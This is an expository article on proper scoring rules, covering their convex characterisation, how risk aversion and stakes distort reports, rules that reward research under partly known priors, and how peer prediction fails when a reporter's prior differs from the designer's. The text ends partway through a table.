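# Proper scoring rules that stay truthful when the reporter's prior differs from the one assumed

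## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and where the reporter's prior matters

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasts, economists to pay people for stating their beliefs, and machine-learning engineers to train models that output probabilities. A scoring rule is *proper* when a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. This guarantee requires someone to observe the outcome. If nobody will, or if the forecaster must do research that takes time or money before she has an opinion worth reporting, the payments usually depend on a guess about what she believed beforehand. If that guess is wrong, her best choice can be to report falsely or to do no research.

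Proper scoring rules began in weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956. Public forecasting tournaments still use these rules, with Brier's at Good Judgement Open and Good's at Metaculus.

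### Beliefs, reports and scores

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who asks an analyst whether a project will succeed. The investor is the *designer*, who chooses the payment formula, and the analyst is the *reporter*. The analyst's *prior* is the joint probability distribution she holds, before any research, over the outcome and everything that she or any other reporter might privately observe. Her *signal* is what she then observes, and her *posterior* is the probabilities she holds after seeing it. Suppose her prior gives the project an even chance, and research turns up favourable evidence for 70% of the projects that go on to succeed and 30% of those that fail. If the evidence is favourable, Bayes' rule raises her probability of success from 0.5 to 0.7.

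She now reports a number p. Let y be 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S(p, y) be the score. If her belief is q, the report p has the expected score

q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every belief q, reporting p = q maximizes the expected score under q. It is strictly proper if no other report achieves that maximum.

Some natural formulas fail this test. A designer might pay the analyst the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is p after a success and 1 − p after a failure. If she believes the probability of success is 0.7, her expected pay is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when she reports p = 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses this linear score as an appealing rule that encourages overstatement.

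The Brier or quadratic rule, S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)², fixes the fault by squaring the error. Its expected score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The report p affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q and negative otherwise. The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. (Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent authors, treat scores as penalties, so lower is better; changing the sign converts between the two conventions.) For an analyst who believes the probability is 0.7, the two rules compare as follows.

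| Report | Brier score if the project succeeds | Brier score if it fails | Expected Brier score | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.154 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.09 | infinite |

If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 raises her expected loss under the Brier rule by 0.04, the same amount as reporting 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the increase is nearly twice as large for 0.9 as for 0.5, and the loss grows without limit as the probability she reports for the actual outcome approaches zero.

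### The convex function behind every proper rule

Brier's and Good's rules belong to a large family of rules that share one geometric description. For a fixed report p, the expected score is a straight line in the belief q, with height S(p, 0) at q = 0 and S(p, 1) at q = 1. Choosing a report therefore means choosing a line. Let G(q) be the highest expected score available to a reporter with belief q. G is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so it is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. Under a proper rule, a reporter with belief q reaches this maximum by reporting q. The line for that report touches G at q and never rises above it, so it is tangent to G there.

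The construction also runs the other way. A designer can draw any convex G she likes and pay along its tangents:

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p) · G′(p)

S(p, 0) = G(p) − p · G′(p)

Here G′(p) is the slope of G at p, or the slope of any supporting line if G has a kink there. The rule is proper because a tangent to a convex function never lies above it. Leonard Savage published this characterisation in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 article proved it rigorously and extended it to outcomes of almost any kind. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex.

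The picture also gives the price of a misreport. A reporter who believes q and reports p collects the tangent drawn at p, so she loses the height of G above that tangent at the point q:

G(q) − G(p) − G′(p) · (q − p).

For the Brier rule, G(q) = 1 − q + q², with slope 2q − 1. At the belief 0.7, the curve's height is 0.79. The tangent at 0.9 touches the curve at height 0.91 and has slope 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is 0.91 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.75. The gap is 0.04, as in the table, and for any belief p and report q it is (p − q)². For the logarithmic rule, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

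A small misreport lowers the expected score only slightly. Under the Brier rule, an analyst who believes 0.7 but reports 0.71 expects to lose one ten-thousandth of a point. How fast the expected loss grows with the size of the misreport depends on how sharply G curves. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Mark Schervish, describe a binary scoring rule as a weighting over yes-or-no decisions, each with a threshold probability at which a decision-maker would switch from one action to the other. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives the threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without bound near 0 and 1. A rule that rewards only naming the more likely outcome puts all its weight on the threshold 1/2. It is proper but not strictly proper, since an analyst who believes 0.7 expects the same score from reporting 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9.

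### Any prior will do when the outcome comes in

The defining inequality holds for every q, so the designer never has to specify q. A second analyst who sees the same favourable evidence but starts from a prior of 0.3 reaches 0.5 by Bayes' rule. Under the Brier rule her best report is 0.5, just as her colleague's is 0.7. Even if the investor holds a third prior and thinks both analysts are wrong, the investor has no reason to change the payments. The guarantee also holds if an analyst misapplies Bayes' rule, because it concerns the belief she ends up with, however she reached it.

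A truthful report can still be inaccurate. If 70% of projects with such evidence do succeed, the second analyst will average 0.75 and her colleague 0.79, so her mistaken prior lowers her score by an average of 0.04 per forecast. But she does not expect that loss, so it gives her no motive to misreport her beliefs.

The guarantee requires the report to be a probability. If the designer asks for the signal itself ("was the evidence favourable?"), someone has to convert the answer into a forecast, which requires a prior. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a rule that pays for a signal report matching the outcome. The payment is one divided by the prior probability of that outcome. They prove the rule strictly proper when the designer knows the prior. Suppose the designer assumes a prior of 0.5 and so pays 2 for any match. An analyst whose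 prior is also 0.5 expects 1.4 from reporting favourable evidence truthfully and 0.6 from denying it. An analyst with a prior of 0.3 expects 1 either way. With a prior of 0.2, the analyst's posterior is only 0.37, so she expects about 0.74 from the truth and 1.26 from the lie. A wrong prior can therefore break truthfulness even though everyone can observe the outcome, because the payment formula uses the designer's prior.

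### Where the prior comes back

For reports that are probabilities, the prior matters again in three settings. First, an analyst deciding whether to do research weighs the effort against the extra score she expects from it, which depends on her prior, so the same payments may motivate one analyst and not another. Second, where there is no *ground truth* (an observable outcome or correct answer), a designer can use *peer prediction*, which scores a report by how well it predicts another reporter's report (the *reference report*), and what a reporter expects her peer to report depends on her prior. Third, a model trained with a proper scoring rule learns the base rate of its training data, so its probabilities can mislead where the event is more or less common than in that data. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem behind this, which is that a scoring rule is proper exactly when the conditional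 distribution of the outcome given the inputs optimises the average score. That distribution is specific to the population that supplied the data.

Peer prediction also changes what a designer can guarantee. When an analyst is scored against an observed outcome, her best report does not depend on what anyone else does, but it does once her pay depends on a colleague's report. The usual standard is then that a payment rule be *incentive compatible*, meaning that truthful reporting is a best choice for each reporter if the others are truthful. A set of reporting strategies is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if no reporter, given her own signal and beliefs, expects to gain by deviating alone, and an *ε-equilibrium* if none expects to gain more than ε by doing so. To compute these expectations, designers commonly assume a *common prior*, which is shared by all reporters and sometimes by the designer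 too. Liu and Chen point out that the original peer-prediction method requires the designer to know the details of the reporters' model, and that a reporter may profit from lying if some of the others lie.

### What the guarantee does assume

A proper scoring rule guarantees truthful reports only from someone who wants a higher expected score and cares about nothing else that bears on the payment. The designer also has to pay the score itself. Meteorologists often rescale an average score against a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier rule the advantage from hedging shrinks toward zero as the number of forecasts grows.

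One formula covers the two best-known ways in which the reporter's own preferences interfere. Let w₁ be what a little extra pay is worth to her if the event happens, and w₀ what it is worth if it does not. At her best report, a small change in p gains as much in one outcome as it loses in the other, once she weights each by its probability and by the worth of money there. For any smooth, strictly proper rule this yields

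reported odds = believed odds × (w₁ / w₀).

The reporter tells the truth when extra money is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. This holds if she is risk neutral, so that the value of extra money doesn't depend on how much she has already won, and if she has no stake in the event that would make money worth more to her under one outcome than the other.

**Risk aversion.** Liu and Saona multiply the Brier rule by 100 and consider an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. Reporting 0.75 earns her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 earns her 75 either way, which she prefers if she is cautious enough. A less cautious analyst shades her report less. If she has exponential utility, the form Liu and Saona study, and would swap an even chance of 0 or 100 for a certain 38, her best report is about 0.68.

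If the designer knows the analyst's utility function, she can cancel the distortion by paying the amount of money whose utility equals an ordinary proper score. Liu and Saona work this out for exponential utility with a risk-aversion coefficient θ. A payment rule s is proper for such a reporter exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs) lie on the tangents of a positive concave function, whereas Savage's characterization of ordinary proper scores uses the tangents of a convex function.

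That remedy requires knowing θ, and a designer who does not know it has few options. Liu and Saona prove that a rule which is proper at every level of risk aversion takes one of two forms, apart from some freedom at reports of exactly 0 or 1. Either the payments do not depend on the report, or the rule pays a fixed higher amount when the outcome that the analyst called likelier occurs and a fixed lower amount when it does not. Such a rule can reveal at most which outcome she thinks likelier, not the probability she assigns to it.

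A *binarized* scoring rule avoids this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a Brier score of 0.91 gives the reporter a 91% chance. With only two possible payoffs, she maximises her chance of the prize whatever the curvature of her utility. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, thinks the evidence on balance favours these rules, but acknowledges a dispute about whether people reduce a lottery over lotteries to a single probability, as the theory requires. Some people depart further from expected utility. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* considers a reporter with rank-dependent utility, who weights outcomes by transformed probabilities. Under a proper rule, she reports the transformed weights, so the designer can recover her belief only after learning the transformation.

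Savage worried about the size of the payments. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006) reproduces passages in which he observed that bigger swings in pay make an expert think harder but also pull her answer further from her real probability. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments would work.

A reporter's stake in the outcome can distort her report. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, imagines a woman who gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovering within the year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together. If it is worth twice as much, the odds formula turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 9, and she reports 18%. Binarized payments, for which Tsakas's 2021 paper derives the odds formula, do not help, because the prize is also worth more to her if he recovers. Further bets on the recovery would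 not reveal the distortion either, because a woman who believed 18% and valued money equally in both cases would make all the same choices.

His remedy is to ask about something in which she has no stake. Suppose the husband takes part in a drug trial and is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no further reason to care which he took. The designer can therefore safely elicit her probability that he took the placebo if he recovers, and her probability that he took it if he does not. Answers of 25% and 56.25%, for instance, imply that she believes he has a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the belief the designer wanted, and a 30% chance on the drug. The method assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule and that the drug has no side effects for her to worry about.

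If only the direction of the distortion is needed, the 2021 paper adds one question. After reporting her candidate's chances, a voter chooses between two lotteries, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first yields either both a cash prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or nothing. The second yields either the prize or the donation. Because the donation makes victory slightly more likely, choosing the first lottery shows that money is worth more to her if the candidate wins, which means her report was too high.

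A reporter can also have a stake in what the designer does with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall where the mayor may hold a ceremony. Unless the scoring rule offsets that interest, she has a reason to skew the forecast towards weather that would send the mayor indoors. Savage noticed a related problem that can arise even without bad faith. If a geologist's opinion helps decide whether a company drills a well, a pessimistic opinion can lead the company not to drill, which leaves no outcome to score the opinion against.

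None of these distortions comes from disagreement about the prior. Risk aversion and stakes would distort an analyst's report even if she shared the designer's prior, and a risk-neutral analyst with no stake reports truthfully whatever her prior. But the designer cannot tell from the report alone whether an analyst has distorted her belief or started from a different prior. Two analysts who see the same favourable evidence may both report 0.68. One started at 0.56, reached 0.75, and lowered her report out of caution. The other started at 0.48 and reported what she believes. Different payments would bring the first analyst's report closer to her belief, but the second analyst's report already matches hers.

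## Paying for effort when the reporter's prior is only partly known

The analysts in the last section had already done their research. An analyst who has not can skip it and report her prior, and that report is still truthful under a proper scoring rule. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, give the example of a conference reviewer who judges a paper by its length, the grammar of its introduction and its reference list. She will read the paper first only if she expects this to raise her payment enough to justify the effort.

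### What research is worth to the reporter

Let m be the analyst's prior probability of success and q the posterior she will hold after research, which she cannot yet predict. If she reports m, her expected score is G(m), where G is the convex function behind the rule. If she does the research and reports q, she expects G(q), averaged over the posteriors she might reach. Her gain from research is therefore

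gain = E[G(q)] − G(m).

By Bayes' rule, the possible posteriors average to m. The average of a convex function is never below its value at the average, so the gain is never negative. She does the research if the gain exceeds its cost to her.

The analyst of the previous section starts at 0.5 and expects to end at 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. Under the Brier rule, G is 0.75 at the prior and 0.79 at both posteriors, so the gain is 0.04, which for this rule equals the variance of the posterior. If the investor instead pays 1 when the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise, then G(p) = max(p, 1 − p), which is 0.5 at the prior and 0.7 at both posteriors. The gain is then 0.20, five times as large, and payments under both rules stay between 0 and 1.

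An analyst who starts at 0.8 and expects to end at 0.7 or 0.9 can expect to gain 0.01 from research under the Brier rule. Under the other rule she gains nothing, because G averages 0.8 over her posteriors and is 0.8 at her prior. She will call success likelier whatever she finds. The colleague from the previous section who starts at 0.3 also gains nothing under that rule. The evidence that takes the first analyst to 0.3 or 0.7 takes him to about 0.16 or to 0.5, and at neither point would he expect to earn more by calling success. All three analysts report truthfully under both rules, but if research costs 0.1, only the first will do any, and only under the second rule.

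### Why the best rule for a known prior has a kink there

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) ask which proper rule gives the largest gain when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Without a cap, no rule would be best, since doubling all payments doubles the gain. They prove that the best G is V-shaped, with two straight lines that meet at the prior.

Any convex G that respects the cap can be replaced by a V made of two straight lines, which run from G's point above the prior to its ends above 0 and 1. Because G is convex, the V is never below it, and the two are equal at the prior, so the gain is at least as large. The lines are also no steeper than G was at its ends, which keeps the payments within the cap. If the slope of the V jumps by w at the prior m, the gain is w times the average of max(q − m, 0), so the best V has the largest w the cap allows.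 Extended across the scale, the two lines are w · m apart at 0 and w · (1 − m) apart at 1. Neither gap can exceed 1, so the largest possible w is 1/max(m, 1 − m).

For the analyst who starts at 0.8, w is 1.25 and the gain is 0.0625, compared with 0.01 under the Brier rule. In practice, the investor could offer her two bets, one paying 0.25 if the project succeeds and the other paying 1 if it fails. At a belief of 0.8, both bets have an expected payoff of 0.2, so even slight evidence would make her prefer one of them.

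Li and colleagues point out that this rule requires the designer to know only the prior, not how the posteriors spread around it. Chen and Yu conclude that the same V is optimal for all reporters who share a prior, even if the quality of their evidence differs. Risk aversion doesn't move the kink either. When Liu and Saona look for the rule under which a reporter with exponential utility would bear the highest research cost, the curve describing its transformed payments is again two straight lines meeting at the prior. The V does depend on effort being a yes-or-no choice. In a 2026 paper by Wu that Liu and Saona describe, the reporter chooses how precisely to measure a continuous quantity, and the rule that elicits the most precision pays the whole budget if her report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

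A V-shaped rule is not strictly proper, but Li and colleagues treat this as a technicality because the designer can mix in a little of a strictly proper rule. With a mix of 99% V-shaped rule and 1% Brier score, the truth is the unique best report, and the gain falls by at most 1%.

A misplaced kink reduces the analyst's gain far more. If the investor believes the first analyst's prior is 0.6 and builds the best V for it, her gain falls from 0.20 to 0.083. It falls to zero if the investor guesses 0.7, or anything beyond either of her posteriors. Li and colleagues note that a designer who doesn't know the prior can estimate it from samples with negligible expected loss. That holds in their model, where the prior is public and the reporter and designer share it. The investor can learn from past outcomes how often projects succeed, but this doesn't help when the analyst's prior differs from that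 rate.

The same work shows how much the choice of rule matters when one piece of effort informs several forecasts. Its motivating case is peer grading, where a student predicts the marks that the teaching staff will give another student's work on n criteria. Suppose each criterion is equally likely to be met or not, and careful reading settles each one independently with probability 1/n. With ten criteria, averaging ten separate scores gives an expected gain of 0.05. Scoring the student only on the criterion she is surest about raises the expected gain to about 0.33, because reading settles at least one criterion about 65% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain. The rule needs the prior mean for each criterion, so the kink problem arises for every one of them.

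### A single rule for every prior

A designer who knows nothing about the prior has to spread the incentive for effort across all beliefs, which makes it weak at each one. The slope of G at a report p is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), so with payments between 0 and 1, the slope can rise by at most 2, from −1 to 1, across the whole range of beliefs. A V-shaped G with its kink at 0.5 puts the entire rise at that point, while the Brier rule spreads it evenly.

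Suppose research always moves an analyst's belief up or down by 0.1, with equal chance. Her gain is then at most 0.05 times the rise in slope between her two posteriors. For analysts who start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the intervals between posteriors do not overlap, so the five analysts share a total rise of 2. At least one of them has a rise of no more than 0.4, which limits her gain to 0.02, so no rule can give all five more than that. The Brier rule gives 0.01, half that maximum, at every prior where such a move is possible. A rule with five equal kinks, one at each of the five priors, gives all five analysts 0.02, but an analyst who starts at 0.2 falls between two kinks and gains nothing.

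Li and colleagues prove a general version. Among all reporters for whom the best tailored rule would yield a gain of c, the Brier rule's smallest gain is exactly c², and the smallest gain under any other single rule is at most 32c². The Brier rule is thus within a constant factor of the best rule that ignores the prior, though the constant is large. Both can fall far short of a tailored rule when research is not very informative. If the best tailored gain is 0.01, the Brier rule may yield as little as 0.0001.

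### Designing for a set of possible priors

Most designers know something between these extremes. Chen and Yu describe that knowledge as a set of *information structures*, each consisting of a prior and a description of how likely each signal is under each outcome. The designer believes that the reporter's information structure is somewhere in the set, assigns no probabilities within it, and chooses G to make the smallest gain in the set as large as possible:

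maximise over G the minimum, over information structures in the set, of E[G(q)] − G(m).

If the set is finite, the problem reduces to a linear program. The gain depends only on the height of G at the priors and posteriors in the set, so the unknowns are those heights and the slope of a supporting line at each point. Some constraints keep every point on or above the supporting lines of the others, so that a convex curve passes through them all. The rest keep the payments within the cap. The resulting G consists of straight segments, and the running time grows polynomially with the number of structures times the number of signals.

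An investor may know that her analyst is one of the two above, starting at either 0.5 or 0.8, but not which. The best G then has a kink at each prior, and the investor can present it as three bets. An analyst who ends below 0.5 takes the bet that pays 1 on failure. One who ends above 0.8 takes the bet that pays 0.43 on success. One who ends in between takes the bet that pays 0.24 on success and 0.76 on failure. Either analyst gains 0.048 from research. If the analyst might also be the colleague who starts at 0.3, the best G has a third kink and the guaranteed gain falls to 0.041.

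| Rule (every payment between 0 and 1) | Gain, prior 0.5 | Gain, prior 0.8 | Gain, prior 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best V for a prior of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Best V for a prior of 0.8 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Brier | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| Best rule for priors 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Best rule for all three | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Covering the third analyst weakens the other two analysts' incentives only slightly, while leaving him out removes his entirely. The guarantee doesn't apply to priors outside the set, so a designer who is unsure whether to include a prior has good reason to include it. The set must also describe what the reporter believes rather than what is true, because she decides whether to do the research based on her own estimate of the gain.

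The prior is usually known only to lie in a range, such as 0.01 to 0.99, which allows infinitely many information structures. Chen and Yu solve the linear program on an evenly spaced grid of priors and bound the error between grid points. If every payment lies between 0 and B, the gains of two information structures differ by at most 2B times the *earth mover's distance* between their distributions of posteriors, which is the average distance one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. That distance is no larger than the *total variation distance* between the two structures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. When the quality of the evidence is known but the prior is not, a grid with N steps puts every structure within 1/N of one on the grid. A grid of 2B/ε steps therefore brings the guarantee within ε of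 the best possible, in time polynomial in B and 1/ε.

The allowance ε is an absolute amount, and the gains in this problem are often tiny. Chen and Yu's simulations illustrate this with a signal that matches the outcome with probability ρ and is otherwise an independent draw from the prior, so a larger ρ means better evidence. Priors range from 0.01 to 0.99. The cap applies to a truthful reporter's expected payment rather than to each payment, which allows the logarithmic rule.

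| Rule | Smallest gain, ρ = 0.25 | Smallest gain, ρ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on a 50-step grid | 0.0149 | 0.000058 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0094 | 0.000276 |
| Quadratic | 0.0024 | 0.000025 |
| V with its kink at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the stronger signal, the computed rule does best. Its smallest gain was 0.0341 on the grid of priors for which the program optimised it, and 0.0149 on a grid twenty times finer. The theoretical allowance for the original grid was about 0.04, more than the whole gain, so the theory alone did not guarantee any gain, and a simulation was needed to show that the rule works. With the weaker signal, the logarithmic rule beats the computed rule by a factor of almost five. A reporter's two posteriors are then only 0.025 apart and the computed rule's neighbouring kinks are 0.02 apart, so for many priors the kinks fall near the edges of the interval between her posteriors,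 where they add little to her gain. A finer grid would presumably help. The V is the optimal rule for a reporter who starts at 0.5, but even with the stronger signal, a reporter who starts above 0.7 or below 0.3 gains nothing from it.

### When the familiar rules are the right ones

When a signal moves beliefs only slightly, the gain is approximately half the curvature of G at the prior times the variance of the posterior. To raise the smallest gain, the designer should make G most curved at the priors where the signal moves beliefs least.

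*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, uses this to find when the two classic rules are best. It again caps expected payments and compares only smooth rules, in the limit as each new piece of evidence becomes less informative. If the designer knows only that the posterior has at least a certain variance, whatever the prior, the worst case lies where G curves least. The quadratic rule has the same curvature everywhere, and no other rule within the cap has a higher minimum curvature, so it is the unique optimum.

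The logarithmic rule is the unique optimum when the reporter starts with no idea of a coin's bias and estimates it from repeated flips. After many flips, one more changes a belief near 0.5 much more than a belief near 0.98. The variance of the change is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is her current probability of heads. The logarithmic rule's curvature is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so the two cancel and the incentive to flip again is almost the same at every belief. The signals in the simulations have the same property, which probably explains why Chen and Yu found that the computed rule moved closer to the logarithmic one as ρ fell.

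Neither result is much help with a single substantial piece of research, for which a rule with well-placed kinks can do much better. The logarithmic result also requires a reporter who can bear unlimited losses, since capping her expected payment does not limit how much she can lose. A designer who cannot charge her money therefore cannot use the logarithmic rule unmodified.

### Other aims, and learning from repetition

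Gabriel Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Information Acquisition* (2019) also plans for the worst case, but for the designer's profit. The designer knows some of the ways an expert could investigate and allows that there may be others. She judges a contract by the profit it guarantees her after she has acted on the report and paid for it. The max-min problem above ignores her profit and treats the payments as a fixed budget. Elias Tsakas uses the term "robust scoring rules" for rules that discourage the reporter from acquiring new information, which is almost the opposite purpose. An experimenter who wants to know what people already believe would spoil the measurement by paying them enough to look up the answer. The gain in the formula above must therefore stay below the cost of research, and scaling down all the payments helps because it shrinks the gain in proportion.

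A designer who hires the same reporter many times can learn what she would otherwise have to assume. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models a designer who begins without knowing what each level of effort costs or what evidence it produces. In every round she announces a scoring rule, the reporter chooses an effort level and reports a belief, and the designer acts on the report, observes the outcome and pays. Because the rules are proper, the reports are truthful, and the designer can learn from them how beliefs are distributed at each effort level. She learns how the costs compare from the reporter's choices under different rules. The paper's algorithm calculates the most profit that each effort level could plausibly yield given the data so far, and aims for the level with the highest potential profit. It then adjusts the payments to leave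 a safety margin, so that estimation errors do not lead the reporter to choose a different level.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the profit lost over T rounds, compared with using the best rule from the start, grows no faster than T^(2/3), so halving the bound on the average loss per round takes eight times as many rounds. The bound increases with the number of effort levels and possible observations but not with the number of possible outcomes. In *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, Wang, Li and Wang (2025) instead aim to identify one near-optimal rule in the same kind of problem. They give one algorithm for a designer who requires a set level of confidence and another for a designer who has a set number of rounds.

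Chen and colleagues assume that the designer sees which effort level the reporter chose but not its cost, that the reporter considers only the current round, and that she knows the true probabilities linking effort, evidence and outcome. A reporter who looked ahead might shirk early on to make her effort seem more costly and raise her later pay. Because the reporter knows the true probabilities, her beliefs are correct given what she has seen, and the designer is learning facts that she already has. If she is instead mistaken about how informative her research will be, her choices still reflect her own estimate of the gain, but the reports that the designer collects show how often each posterior actually occurs, which may differ from how often she expected it.

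## Scoring a report against another person's report, and how a wrong prior breaks it

Every payment in the last section depended on an outcome that the designer eventually sees. A booking site that asks guests whether they had a good stay sees no such outcome, because only the guest knows what her stay was like. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes other cases, where the outcome comes too late to motivate anyone or depends on the report itself. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate can make her own negative rating come true. In all these cases, the designer can check a report only against other people's reports.

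Paying guests whose reports agree does not keep them truthful when one answer is much more common than the other. Miller and colleagues give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if the site pays for agreement, she will claim to be satisfied too.

Suppose that five in eight hotels are well run and please 90% of their guests, while the rest please only 50%. Three-quarters of all stays are then good. By Bayes' rule, a guest who had a good stay raises her probability that the hotel is well run from 62.5% to 75%, and thinks there is an 80% chance that another guest there also had a good stay. A guest who had a bad stay thinks there is a 25% chance that the hotel is well run and a 60% chance that the other guest had a good stay. Even a disappointed guest therefore thinks the other guest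 was probably satisfied, so a payment for agreement gives her a reason to say "good".

### The peer-prediction method

Miller and colleagues' solution, published in *Management Science* in 2005, is the peer-prediction method. The guest reports only her signal, "good" or "bad". The site uses its assumed prior to calculate the probability that a guest with that signal should assign to her peer reporting "good", which here is 0.8 or 0.6. It then treats this number as the guest's forecast and scores it against the peer's report with a proper scoring rule. The guest does not have to state a probability or apply Bayes' rule.

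Truthful reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the guest and the site share the prior. Suppose that the peer reports truthfully, and let q(s) be the site's probability of a "good" reference report given the guest's signal s. Because the prior is shared, q(s) is also the guest's belief after she observes s. If she reports s, the site scores q(s), and if she reports the other signal, it scores a forecast she does not hold. A strictly proper rule gives her own belief the higher expected score, so she prefers to report truthfully. The same argument applies to her peer.

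The proof assumes that the two signals lead to different forecasts, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. They show that it fails only for a set of priors with probability zero. If the forecasts are close together, though, the incentive to report truthfully is weak. Under the quadratic (Brier) rule, a lie in the hotel example lowers the guest's expected score by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, whichever signal the guest observed.

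The incentive to form an opinion at all is even weaker. A guest who says "good" without thinking about her stay can expect a score of 0.81, while one who thinks about it and answers truthfully can expect 0.82. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all the payments by a constant. If thinking about the stay takes effort she values at 1, the site has to multiply the scores by more than 100. It can also add a constant to keep every payment positive, since neither change affects which report is best.

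### One threshold decides every report

A guest whose prior differs from the site's faces the same payments. Let b be her own probability that the peer will report "good". Under the quadratic rule, saying "good" earns her 0.96 if the peer says "good" and 0.36 if the peer says "bad". Saying "bad" earns 0.84 and 0.64. The expected advantage of saying "good" is therefore

0.12 · b − 0.28 · (1 − b) = 0.4b − 0.28,

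which is positive when b is above 0.70. Her signal affects her choice only through b.

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett write any peer-prediction rule for two signals as a table of four payments. For every such table, the advantage of saying "good" is linear in b, so it changes sign at most once. The table below compares four rules, using the site's assumed prior for those that need one.

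| Rule | Say "good", peer "good" | Say "good", peer "bad" | Say "bad", peer "good" | Say "bad", peer "bad" | Say "good" if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.707 |
| Agreement, paid 1/prior | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Agreement, paid equally | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The quadratic rule's threshold is halfway between the two forecasts because the expected squared loss is smaller for whichever forecast is nearer to the guest's belief. The logarithmic rule's loss is not symmetric, so its threshold is slightly higher.

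The third rule is Liu and Chen's 1/prior rule, with a peer's report in place of the observed outcome. Saying "good" is better when b/0.75 exceeds (1 − b)/0.25, that is, when b is above the base rate of 0.75. If a guest shares the site's prior, her b is above 0.75 after a good stay and below it after a bad one, so she tells the truth. These payments are four times those of the last section's V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.75. With payments capped at 1, thinking about the stay is worth 0.05 to the guest, five times as much as under the quadratic rule.

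Any threshold strictly between 0.6 and 0.8 makes truthful reporting an equilibrium under the assumed prior, so the first three rules are equally good if the site's prior is correct. The equal payment for agreement fails even then, because its threshold of 0.5 is below both beliefs.

### Which reporters lie

Two guests with different priors illustrate the effect of the threshold. The site assumes that 62.5% of hotels are well run. An optimist thinks 86% are, so even after a bad stay she gives a probability of 0.72 that her peer had a good one. A pessimist thinks only 43% are, and after a good stay he gives a probability of 0.73 that his peer had one too. Both agree with the site about the share of guests each kind of hotel pleases, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and expect their peers to be truthful.

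Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the optimist says "good" after a bad stay because her belief of 0.72 is above both thresholds. The pessimist's belief of 0.73 is also above them, so he truthfully reports his good stay. Under the 1/prior rule, both say "bad" because their beliefs are below 0.75, so the optimist is now truthful and the pessimist misreports his good stay. His stay raised his belief from 0.67 to 0.73, but the rule compares that belief with the site's base rate of 0.75 instead of his own prior.

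The scoring rule therefore affects how far a guest's prior can differ from the site's before she lies. If she disagrees with the site only about the share of hotels that are well run, she tells the truth after either kind of stay when her estimate of that share is in the following range.

| Rule | Share of well-run hotels at which a guest always tells the truth | Optimist (86%, bad stay) | Pessimist (43%, good stay) |
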